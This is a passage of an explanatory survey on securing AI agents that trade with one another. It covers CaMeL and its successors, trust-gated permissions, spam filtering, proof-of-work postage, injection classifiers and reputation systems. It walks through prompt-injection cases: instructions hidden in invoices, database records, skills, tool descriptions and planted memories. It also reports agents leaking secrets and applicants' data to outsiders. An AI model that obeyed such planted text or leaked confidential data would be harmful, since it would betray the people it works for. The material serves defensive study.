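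All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent's job is to write a comment that outsiders can read, so it could put the secret in the comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that a check cannot prevent this if it ignores the content and amount of data. They also tried a filter that blocked any outgoing message containing the secret. In full workflows, it stopped every leak but let only 20% of legitimate tasks finish, because most of those tasks involved sending confidential material to someone entitled to it.

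### When instructions and data are the same text

A language model might follow instructions it finds in a file. The compiler in Hardy's story would never do this, although the user's text could change where it wrote. A language model receives its principal's request, messages from other agents and the contents of documents as one stream of text, and nothing in the text reliably distinguishes an instruction from a quotation. Access control for such agents has to allow for the possibility that any agent that has read untrusted text is now following the instructions of whoever wrote it.

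One example is the agent "skill", a package of instructions, code and other files that a user installs to teach an agent a new kind of task. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 104 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source agents that let text in a skill reach sensitive operations such as running commands. Of their 2,963 tests with 633 real skills, 743 (25.1%) reached the vulnerable code. Ordinary skills often use the same routes that a malicious one would need, so this figure does not measure how many skills are malicious.

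Developers can train models to resist such instructions, or use classifiers to filter them out, but both depend on a model recognising an attack. Developers can also track where each piece of data came from and use a conventional program to control what that data may influence.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes this approach. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of the design. Applied to the request "Pay this month's toner invoice", it works as follows:

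1. The privileged model sees the request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the invoice.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools, so it cannot pay anyone or send anything.
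4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy check on the tool, the values and their tags, and either allows the payment or blocks it.

CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, although they describe data and are not tickets held by an agent.

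Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The instruction fails because the program has no step that sends email, and the invoice cannot add one. A hidden instruction to change the account number is more dangerous, because the program reads an account number from the invoice. If the policy check allows payments only to account numbers from the manufacturer's own supplier list, the interpreter blocks the payment because the number came from the invoice.

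The drawback is that the agent has to plan before it sees the data. If the invoice turns out to be a reminder about an earlier bill, an ordinary agent can look for that bill, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in performance on 112 industrial-equipment tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The tests used no policy checks, so these figures do not include legitimate actions that a policy would have blocked.

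CaMeL is one of several systems that track data in this way. Another, Fides, labels data by confidentiality and integrity and enforces the labels as the agent runs, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Such labels can accumulate until the agent is unable to finish its task, for example if it reads one untrusted web page and everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. *APPA* (2026) proposes letting the agent inspect untrusted material in a separate, confined process, and adding rules for how it can recover when a check blocks an action.

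Tracking is also hard when a single model both reads the data and decides what to do. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a certain tool if an email contains "urgent". The email determines whether the tool runs, but none of its text appears in the command, so a system that looks for copied text will miss the email's influence.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still form an insecure system. They set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One database record contained a hidden instruction. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the record as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent,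 which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. One contains instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything returned by a tool out of it. The other contains data, which the receiving agent can use but its planning model never sees. The coordinator's instruction would be "Send the attached text to the attached recipient", and the summary would go in the data part.

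Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with 949 attacked tasks for each of the five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial-equipment tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the task success rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

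Most of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these attacks could not be used to measure whether it benefited. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because in a large public competition, some attacks that adapted to their targets worked on every leading model tested.

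Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. The purchasing agent and a stranger's sales agent have no such relationship, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave exchanges between equals to future work. Even within a hierarchy, untrusted data can determine which planned branch a program takes. If the plan is to buy from whichever seller quotes less, a seller can still win the order with a false quote.

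CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before it runs. CaMeL applies its policies to one action at a time, so if a payment needs the manager's approval and the plan never asks for it, the agent may collect quotes for an hour before the payment fails. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a simplified map of every path it could take, then use a standard verification tool to check that every path follows rules such as "approval comes before payment". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

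### Letting trust set permissions

The designs above set permissions according to the task. Some researchers propose also basing permissions on how much the system trusts an agent, so that a partner with a good record can do more than a newcomer. One risk is that an agent told to trust a partner will give away too much.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 1,488 exchanges between agents. In each of 19 scenarios, set in companies, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help. For example, a project manager's agent might need a team's total pay for a budget. The holder should give only the total, but might add names and individual salaries. Xu and colleagues set the holder's trust in the other agent at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured over-exposure, the share of exchanges in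 which the holder revealed more than the task required. They also calculated "authorization drift", the variance of the over-exposure rate across the three trust levels.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |

All four models revealed more as trust rose, and Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, was the most sensitive to trust. Over-exposure also depended on the framework, the software that connected the agents. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek's over-exposure was 12% with the framework in the table and 38% with another. The drift figure is less informative than the rates because it is a variance, which is positive whether over-exposure rises or falls with trust.

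Xu and colleagues tested two defences on DeepSeek and Llama. The first divided sensitive information among several holders, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At trust 0.9, this reduced over-exposure from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama. At trust 0.1, it increased over-exposure from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek and from 5% to 15% for Llama. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to their strict measure, which counts the extra messages between holders as slight exposure. The second defence was a guardian agent that coached the holder and checked its replies before it sent them. At trust 0.9, this reduced over-exposure to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama. With either defence, over-exposure at trust 0.9 remained well above the undefended rates at trust 0.1.

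Xu and colleagues call their result the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, because trust helps agents cooperate but also makes them leak information. The evidence for the leaks is stronger than the evidence for the cooperation. The success rates they report for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the graph they cite for the success rates shows over-exposure.

The researchers also set the level of trust in this experiment, so the agents did not build it through experience. In one scenario, the prompt told a manager that she either trusted a client very much or did not trust him at all. Xu and colleagues write that the trust level also governed how readily the holder refused and how much detail it gave, so part of the effect may be built into the setup. The agents had no tools or memory. The study therefore shows that telling a model to trust its partner can make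 it reveal secrets more readily, but it does not show what happens when trust develops over many transactions. Least privilege would avoid the salary leak at any trust level, because an agent that can look up only the team's total pay has no individual salaries to reveal.

### Trust-gated capability control

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) replied with a design that they say breaks the paradox. They argue that a single trust score is dangerous because an agent can keep it high by being agreeable. Their system uses five scores: epistemic (whether the agent's information is correct), behavioural (whether it cooperates), role (whether it keeps to its job), social and institutional. The scores come from repeated checks of the agent's conduct.

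A low score also reduces the scores that depend on it. Let E be the epistemic score, T a score that depends on it, and C the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. If T depends on nothing else, the adjusted score is

T × (1 − C × (1 − E))

Suppose an agent scores 0.2 on the epistemic layer and 0.9 on the other four, each of which depends only on the epistemic score with C = 0.5. Their adjusted scores are 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54. The system then combines the five adjusted scores T₁ to T₅, using weights w₁ to w₅ that add up to 1:

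(w₁T₁ᵖ + … + w₅T₅ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here p is a negative number chosen by the designer, not the probability of reliability. As p becomes more negative, the combined score approaches the agent's lowest score, which the weakest-link rule would use. With equal weights and p = −6, the value Nipu and colleagues used, this agent's combined score is 0.26, compared with 0.76 for a simple average of its original scores. If making payments requires a score of 0.55, the agent could pay under the simple average but not under the combined score.

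An agent gets a permission only if its combined score reaches the threshold for that permission and its score on each layer the permission requires reaches that layer's threshold. The system repeats the test at every step and withdraws the permission as soon as the agent fails.

Nipu and colleagues tested this only in a numerical simulation of one agent, with no language model or real tasks, and with random draws in place of the checks. At step 80 the simulated agent's epistemic reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, while its behaviour stayed agreeable 93% of the time. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the permission after an average of 3.1 steps. Nipu and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, good behaviour cannot make up for a low enough score on a layer that all the others depend on.

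The most important of those assumptions is that every layer has a check that can detect failure. In the simulation, the agent began failing the epistemic checks as soon as it turned bad. But a seller that saves its dishonesty for one large order would pass every check until that order. Even a three-step delay leaves time for an irreversible transfer. The weakest-link rule may also produce more false positives. If each of an honest agent's five scores has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly low, the chance that at least one is wrongly low is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

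A more cautious arrangement would let trust scores reduce permissions but never raise them above a limit set by the task. For example, if the task caps each payment at $500, a low score could stop the purchasing agent from making any payments, but even a perfect score would not let it send $900.

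## Spam filtering: sorting unwanted messages and making them costly to send

Authentication and access control do little to stop a seller's agent from sending the purchasing agent a thousand useless offers a day, because the offers may come from a real company and need no special permission. Email has the same problem with spam, which is unsolicited messages sent in bulk. Email providers rely mostly on filters, which sort messages as they arrive. Researchers have also proposed making senders pay for each message, so that sending millions is no longer profitable.

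### One email's path through a filter

Suppose an email with the text "Guaranteed discount on toner" reaches the manufacturer's mail server. The server starts with the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, and makes three checks:

1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework). The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. The receiving server checks that this email came from one of them.
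2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server adds a digital signature, and the receiving server checks it with a public key that the domain's owner publishes.
3. **DMARC** (Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance). The receiving server compares the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the domain in the "From" line.

Without DMARC, a fraudster could pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain and still put the manufacturer's bank in the "From" line. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), requires at least one of the two to pass for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The owner of the "From" domain can require an exact match or accept another domain of the same organisation, and can ask receivers to quarantine or reject email that fails. Receivers don't have to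 comply, and Herr and Levine point out that some authorised email fails the checks.

A pass means only that the domain's owner authorised its use. The email may still be unsafe or unwanted, and DMARC does not deal with domains that look like a familiar one. A spammer who registers a new domain and sets it up correctly can pass all three checks.

The server then checks blocklists of known spammers' network addresses and counts how much the sender has sent recently. Blocklists can hurt people who don't send spam. In *Proof of Work can Work* (2006), Liu and Camp note that a sender's standing may suffer because of others on the same network.

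Gmail applies its strictest rules to bulk senders, which send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from all senders, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the count covers all messages from the same main domain, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting its email between subdomains. Gmail may delay or reject messages from senders that fail the checks, or put them in the spam folder, and Google began enforcing this more strictly in November 2025. Google also tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%, or 15 reports per 5,000 messages.

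If the toner email gets this far, the filter scores its content. The server then delivers it, puts it in a spam folder or rejects it. A temporary rejection lets the sender try again later.

### Scoring the content

Naive Bayes is a simple way to calculate the probability that an email is spam from the words in it. The filter learns from emails that people have already sorted, by counting how often each word appears in spam and in honest email. Let S stand for spam, H for honest email, and w₁ to wₙ for the words. By Bayes' rule,

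P(S | w₁, …, wₙ) = P(S) × P(w₁, …, wₙ | S) / P(w₁, …, wₙ)

The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within spam and within honest email, each word appears independently of the others. The probability of all the words together is then the product of their separate probabilities. Dividing the formula for spam by the same formula for honest email cancels the denominator and leaves the odds:

P(S | words) / P(H | words) = P(S) / P(H) × P(w₁ | S) / P(w₁ | H) × … × P(wₙ | S) / P(wₙ | H)

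Each word's fraction is its likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the word is in spam than in honest email. Suppose 40% of the manufacturer's incoming email is spam, so the odds before reading are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. "Guaranteed" is 20 times as common in spam, and "discount" is three times as common. "Toner" is only a tenth as common in spam, because the manufacturer gets a lot of honest email about toner. The odds are therefore

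2/3 × 20 × 3 × 0.1 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean a spam probability of 4/5, or 0.8. Programs usually add the logarithms of these numbers instead of multiplying them, which gives the same answer.

The independence assumption is often wrong. If "guaranteed" and "refund" almost always appear together and each has a ratio of 20, the filter multiplies the odds by 400, although the second word adds almost no information. This can make the filter far too confident.

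Whether to block the email depends on how bad each mistake would be. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives a general rule that reduces here to blocking when the odds of spam exceed the loss from blocking an honest email divided by the loss from delivering spam. If blocking an honest email is nine times as bad as delivering spam, the odds must exceed 9, which means a probability above 0.9. The toner email has a 0.8 probability of being spam, so the filter should deliver it. Blocking it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while delivering it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

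A spam folder can be better than either. If an honest email put there costs 2, because the recipient finds it late, and spam put there costs nothing, the expected cost is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Dimmock (2005), in *Using trust and risk for access control in Global Computing*, weighed explicit costs and benefits this way for both spam detection and access control.

### How spammers adapt

Early naive Bayes filters were quite successful. Dalvi and colleagues report that spammers then learned to add words typical of legitimate email and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. When filters adapted, spammers changed their methods again.

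Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that would bring an email below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. For example, an email containing only "Guaranteed discount" has odds of 2/3 × 20 × 3 = 40, above the threshold of 9. Removing "guaranteed" would lower the odds to 2, and adding "toner" would lower them to 4. If removing "guaranteed" loses three units of profit, adding "toner" loses one, and delivery is worth two, the spammer will add "toner".

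A filter can account for this by calculating the spammer's best disguise and adjusting the score to match. Dalvi and colleagues found in spam experiments that such a filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But they assumed that each side knew the other's costs, and that the spammer did not expect the filter to do this, whereas a real spammer would respond to the new filter too.

Regular retraining on recent email is therefore necessary, but it always lags behind changes in spam. Fawcett, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, criticised the habit of treating spam filtering as a static problem. Dalvi and colleagues add that even methods for data that changes over time do not allow the change to depend on the filter itself. For example, once a filter treats the word "guaranteed" as a sign of spam, spammers have a reason to stop using it.

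Keeping the filter secret gives limited protection. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones get through. They proved that if the filter adds up word scores, as naive Bayes does, the spammer can find a message that passes with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. The number of tests needed stays manageable as the number of words grows, and the spammer doesn't have to learn the whole filter, which could be far harder.

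Explaining why a message was rejected can help both honest senders and spammers. Google gives the reason when it rejects an email, so an honest company can fix a faulty DKIM setup. But an equally precise explanation of the content score would let a spammer learn what passes the filter with many fewer tests.

### Computational postage and Hashcash

Spam is profitable because sending it costs almost nothing. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making the sender's computer do a small calculation for every message, as a kind of postage. The calculation has to be slow to do but quick to check, for instance ten seconds for the sender and a hundredth of a second for the recipient. It works like this:

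1. The sender's computer combines the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number.
2. It solves a puzzle based on that number and sends the answer with the message.
3. The recipient's computer checks the answer and the time, and discards the message if either is wrong.

One of their puzzles is to find a square root in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a prime number counts. If the prime is 23 and the message produces 13, then 6 is an answer, because 6² = 36 leaves a remainder of 13. With a prime of about 300 digits, finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications, but checking it takes only one. Because the puzzle depends on the message and recipient, a spammer cannot solve it once and reuse the answer for a million people.

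In Dwork and Naor's scheme, recipients could keep a list of frequent correspondents who did not have to solve a puzzle to email them. Organisations with a legitimate reason to send bulk email could pay a fee to an authority that knew a shortcut for solving the puzzles.

Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed independently in 1997, needs no central authority. The sender tries random numbers until a hash of the recipient's address, the date and the number begins with enough zeros. Finding a hash that begins with 20 binary zeros takes about a million tries on average, and each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient computes only one hash to check the result. Back (2002) explains in *Hashcash* that the recipient also has to keep a record of used tokens, as with nonces. An attacker might also spend a year preparing tokens to use on a single day, so Back suggested including something unpredictable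 in the puzzle, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

Both schemes favour people with fast computers. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a desktop computer of the time might have taken an hour on a handheld one. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, narrowed the gap with puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed does. Their puzzles took only about four times as long on a television set-top box as on a workstation.

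### Why a uniform price fails

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle would have to be if every email carried one. They estimated that the average computer sent 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton consider a spammer who buys computers. Each computer costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another $1 a day per computer for their labour. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At that price, a computer must send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so each puzzle must take at least 86,400/2,000 seconds, or about 43, to keep a computer from exceeding that number.

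The security calculation assumes that spammers have hijacked a million computers and pay nothing for them. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so limiting spam to 1% of that would allow 250 million spam messages a day, or 250 per hijacked computer. To hold each computer to that limit, each puzzle must take 346 seconds to solve.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack computers |
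|---|---|---|
| Spam limit per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average honest use | 8 times | 4 times |
| Honest customers over the limit in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the limit in an active hour | 5% | 13% |

The margin in the first column is 8 rather than 33 because spammers might have computers four times as fast as honest users'. The last two rows come from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The hourly figures are worse because spammers' computers can solve puzzles all day, while many honest users turn theirs on shortly before sending email. Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a margin of many orders of magnitude.

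This objection still holds even though computers have become faster since 2004, because a harder puzzle would cancel out the extra speed. The margin depends on how much honest people send compared with how much spammers can send. A commentator on the website CircleID reported that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme unusable.

### Varying the price

The replies mostly accept that requiring the same amount of computation from every sender fails. Liu and Camp proposed setting the amount by the sender's record. To justify requiring more from newcomers, they cite an estimate that over 95% of email from previously unseen network addresses was malicious. In their simpler version, a new sender must spend 350 seconds of computation on each of the first 14 emails, about 80 minutes in all, and ten seconds on each email after that. If a filter flags one email as spam, the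 requirement returns to 350 seconds.

False positives add a lot of computing time for honest senders. Liu and Camp assume that the filter wrongly flags about 1% of honest email. If each flag means the sender must do the longer computation for another 14 emails, an established honest sender does it about 13% of the time and spends an average of 55 seconds per email. A spammer whom the filter catches 98% of the time spends almost 350 seconds on every email. The honest sender's 55 seconds is far less than the 346 required if everyone is treated the same, but still more than the 43 that Laurie and Clayton considered too much.

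Liu and Camp's more elaborate version gradually reduces the computing time required to send an email. They calculate an average of 13 seconds per email for a week's first 525 emails, but this can't be right, since every email in that version requires at least 50 seconds. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, kept only the idea of a high and a low work requirement, and acknowledged that few had adopted proof of work against spam.

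Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring proof of work only for email that a filter has already flagged as suspicious. Adam Back pointed to a system that required it only for introductions, so established correspondents could write without it. Laurie (2004), in the mailing-list post *Proof-of-work analysis*, conceded that this might change the calculations but thought it would add many complications. Back was using Hashcash more modestly, as evidence in an email's favour that could keep a filter from wrongly marking it as spam.

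Deposits are another way to charge spammers more than honest senders. The sender puts up ten cents with each message, and the recipient can claim it by reporting the message as spam. If recipients claim the deposit on 1% of honest messages and 80% of spam, the average cost is 0.1 cents for an honest message and 8 cents for spam. But a dishonest recipient could invite offers, report them as spam and keep the deposits.

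Quotas let everyone send a fixed number of messages for free. They suit people who write little, but they work only if identities are scarce. A million hijacked computers, each with a quota of 100 messages a day, could still send 100 million a day.

### Messages between agents

An agent can filter incoming messages in much the same way. Before the language model reads anything, a separate program checks the sender's signature, applies blocklists and rate limits, scores the content, and quarantines doubtful messages. Filtering first also saves money, because running a language model on a message can cost more than sending it.

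Uniform postage would work even worse for agents than for people, because honest agents often send in bulk. If the purchasing agent asks 500 sellers for a quote, solving a 43-second puzzle for each message would take its computer six hours, and 346-second puzzles would take two days.

Fraud can also earn far more per message than advertising. Suppose one fraudulent message in 10,000 earns $900. Each message then earns nine cents on average, so only a fee above nine cents would deter the fraudster. At that price, 500 requests for quotes would cost $45, nearly half of the $100 the purchasing agent hoped to save. A refundable deposit or a fee charged only for introductions would burden the agent less, especially if it deals mostly with familiar sellers.

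Language models also weaken content scoring because they can write many variations in the style of honest email. If each word appears equally often in spam and honest email, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the score stays at the prior, which is 0.4 in the toner example. The filter then has to rely on evidence about the sender.

People may do something similar. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, host Rob Wiblin worried that AI could produce so much convincing junk that people would stop trusting anything. Mercier, a cognitive scientist, replied that people judge plausible claims mainly by their source, so more junk should not change much as long as trusted sources remain reliable. An agent has less reason for confidence if its trusted partners can be hijacked. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based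 AI Agents*, warns that one compromised agent in a company's system can spread malicious instructions to other agents because they trust it.

### Screening for injected instructions

A missed prompt injection can hijack an agent, which is worse than the few seconds a person loses to missed spam. Some developers therefore use an injection classifier, a program that reads incoming text before the agent does and estimates the probability that it contains an injected instruction.

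The rule for blocking injections is the same as for spam, but wrong decisions do different amounts of harm. If a successful injection is nine times as bad as losing an honest message, the classifier should block whenever the probability of an injection exceeds 0.1. This low threshold will catch more attacks but also more harmless text, which might include a colleague's note saying "Ignore my last email and use the new price list" or a security newsletter that quotes an attack to explain it.

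Even rare false positives add up over a long task. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless documents and an agent has to read 50 of them, the chance that at least one is blocked is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Quarantining flagged text, for example by passing it to a model that has no tools, reduces the damage.

Missed attacks also add up over repeated attempts. If a classifier catches 95% of attacks and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from each refusal, like Lowd and Meek's spammer, should do better. A detection rate from a fixed set of attacks can therefore be misleading, which is why Peters-Gill and colleagues warned against calling GPT-5.5 immune.

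A classifier at the inbox can also miss attacks that arrive by another route. Chu divides agent systems into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination between agents, and argues that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a malicious tool can carry hidden instructions in its description. Other attacks put false records in an agent's memory, where they may have no effect until weeks later. Chu cites a 2025 experiment, MINJA, in which such records were planted with a 98.2% success rate using only queries to the agent. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that build up from one session to the next, so they provide no detection rates for them.

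## Reputation: judging agents by their past conduct

An agent's past behaviour may show whether it is honest when the wording and signature of its offer do not. A reputation system collects reports of how agents behaved in earlier dealings and uses them to predict how they will behave next. It usually produces either an estimate of p, the probability that another agent is reliable, or a ranking of agents from most to least trusted.

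### An agent's own records

The purchasing agent can start by counting its own dealings with a seller. If r of them went well and s went badly, the method that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed estimates p as

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with eight good deliveries and two bad ones scores (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The formula comes from assuming at first that the agent's probability p of making a good delivery is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, then updating after each delivery. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary good delivery and one imaginary bad one to the record. A newcomer has only the imaginary ones, so it scores 1/2.

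A score of 0.5 is too low for the purchasing agent to pay $900 in advance, which requires more than 0.9, but the agent can begin with payment on delivery, which requires 0.2. After nine good deliveries and no bad ones, the seller scores 10/11, or about 0.91, and the agent can start paying in advance. A single bad delivery raises the number of good ones needed from nine to 18.

A newcomer and a seller with 50 good deliveries and 50 bad ones both score 0.5, although the agent knows far more about the second. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) therefore also calculates a confidence level, the probability that the true p lies within a chosen distance of the estimate. If that distance is 0.1, confidence is 20% for the newcomer and about 96% for the seller with 100 deliveries. The low confidence gives the agent a reason to ask other agents about the newcomer, while asking about the other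 seller would waste time.

The basic formula treats p as fixed, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out, so it reacts slowly when a good seller turns bad. After 20 good deliveries followed by five bad ones, the seller still scores 21/27, or 0.78. To fix this, Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies its old totals by this factor before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.8, the same seller scores 0.38.

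Forgetting also limits how high a score can get. With a factor of 0.8, the weighted total of good deliveries cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, so the highest possible score is 6/7 (about 0.86) and no seller could qualify for advance payment. A factor of 0.9 raises the limit to 0.92, but the seller that turned bad still scores 0.55 after five bad deliveries. Bad behaviour fades from the record too. With a factor of 0.8, ten more good deliveries would bring the seller from 0.38 back to 0.81.

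### Reports from other agents

The purchasing agent has never dealt with most sellers, but other buyers may have. The agent could add these buyers' totals to its own if every buyer reported honestly and sellers treated all buyers alike. But a buyer may misreport because it is a friend of the seller or a competitor, and a seller may give better service to its largest customers.

One way to filter the reports is to discard those that differ most from the rest, which works only if most witnesses are honest. TRAVOS instead judges each witness by what happened after its earlier reports:

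1. The agent converts the new report into a score. A report of eight good deliveries and two bad ones gives 0.75.
2. It looks up past occasions when the same witness gave a similar score, here between 0.6 and 0.8, and counts how the agent's own dealings then turned out.
3. From those counts, it calculates the probability that the true success rate after such reports is also between 0.6 and 0.8. This is the witness's accuracy.
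4. It moves the report towards the position of knowing nothing. The lower the accuracy, the further it moves.

The effect on the report of eight good deliveries and two bad ones is as follows:

| Agent's own dealings after similar reports | Accuracy | What the report counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 7 good, 3 bad | 0.54 | 2.15 good, 0.81 bad |
| None | 0.20 | 0.54 good, 0.26 bad |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 0.006 | 0.01 good, 0.01 bad |

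A liar might try to outweigh everyone else by claiming thousands of deliveries, but TRAVOS reduces large claims the most. If the witness in the first row reported 7,500 good deliveries and 2,500 bad ones, TRAVOS would count them as only about 6.5 good and 3.3 bad.

Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 101 sellers and 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses reversed their reports, so a score of 0.9 became 0.1. When half or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS estimated the sellers' reliability at least as accurately as a method that discards unusual reports. Unlike that method, TRAVOS also improved with experience. When all 20 witnesses lied, both methods did worse than assuming p = 0.5 for every seller.

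An agent using TRAVOS needs time to learn which witnesses to ignore. When half the witnesses lied and the agent had only ten past dealings to judge each one by, combining their reports with its own experience temporarily worked worse than using its experience alone. The problem disappeared with 20 past dealings per witness. TRAVOS also assumes that behaviour stays the same, so a witness could mislead the agent by reporting honestly on 50 sellers and then lying about the one it secretly owns.

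### EigenTrust: weighting raters by their own standing

An agent in a large network may know nothing about the witnesses either. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) introduced in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, gives each agent a single score based on everyone's ratings, and gives more weight to raters who themselves have high scores. It was designed for file-sharing networks, in which users' computers, called peers, download files directly from each other. It works like this:

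1. Each agent i calculates a local score for every agent j it has dealt with: the number of satisfactory dealings minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. Negative scores become zero.
2. Agent i divides each local score by the sum of all its local scores. The results, cᵢⱼ, add up to 1, so no agent can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. To judge a stranger k, agent i asks the agents it knows and weights each answer by its trust in that agent: tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ.
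4. It then asks their acquaintances, and so on. As the circle widens, every agent's results normally approach the same list of scores.

Suppose A has had seven good dealings and one bad one with B, and two good ones with C. A's local scores for B and C are 6 and 2, which normalize to 0.75 and 0.25. B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C trusts only A. Two dishonest agents, D and E, have never dealt with the others and give all their trust to each other. If all five start with a score of 0.2, D and E pass their combined 0.4 back and forth, and repeating the calculation never reduces it.

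Kamvar and colleagues prevent this with pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. At each repetition, a fixed share a of the total trust goes to the pre-trusted peers, and only the rest follows the ratings:

new scores = (1 − a) × (scores passed on through the ratings) + a × (share for pre-trusted peers)

If A is the only pre-trusted agent and a = 0.2, the scores settle at 0.49 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.22 for C and zero for D and E. An agent that has rated nobody, or trusts nobody, counts as trusting the pre-trusted agents.

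The protection weakens once an honest agent makes a mistake. If D serves B well a few times and B moves a tenth of its trust from C to D, then D and E together end up with 11% of all trust. E gets nearly half of this without having served any honest agent.

EigenTrust scores are also relative, so they are not estimates of p. A score of 0.29 does not mean that B is reliable 29% of the time, and the purchasing agent cannot compare it with a threshold of 0.9. Even if every agent in the network cheated, the least dishonest one would get the highest score.

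### The EigenTrust simulation

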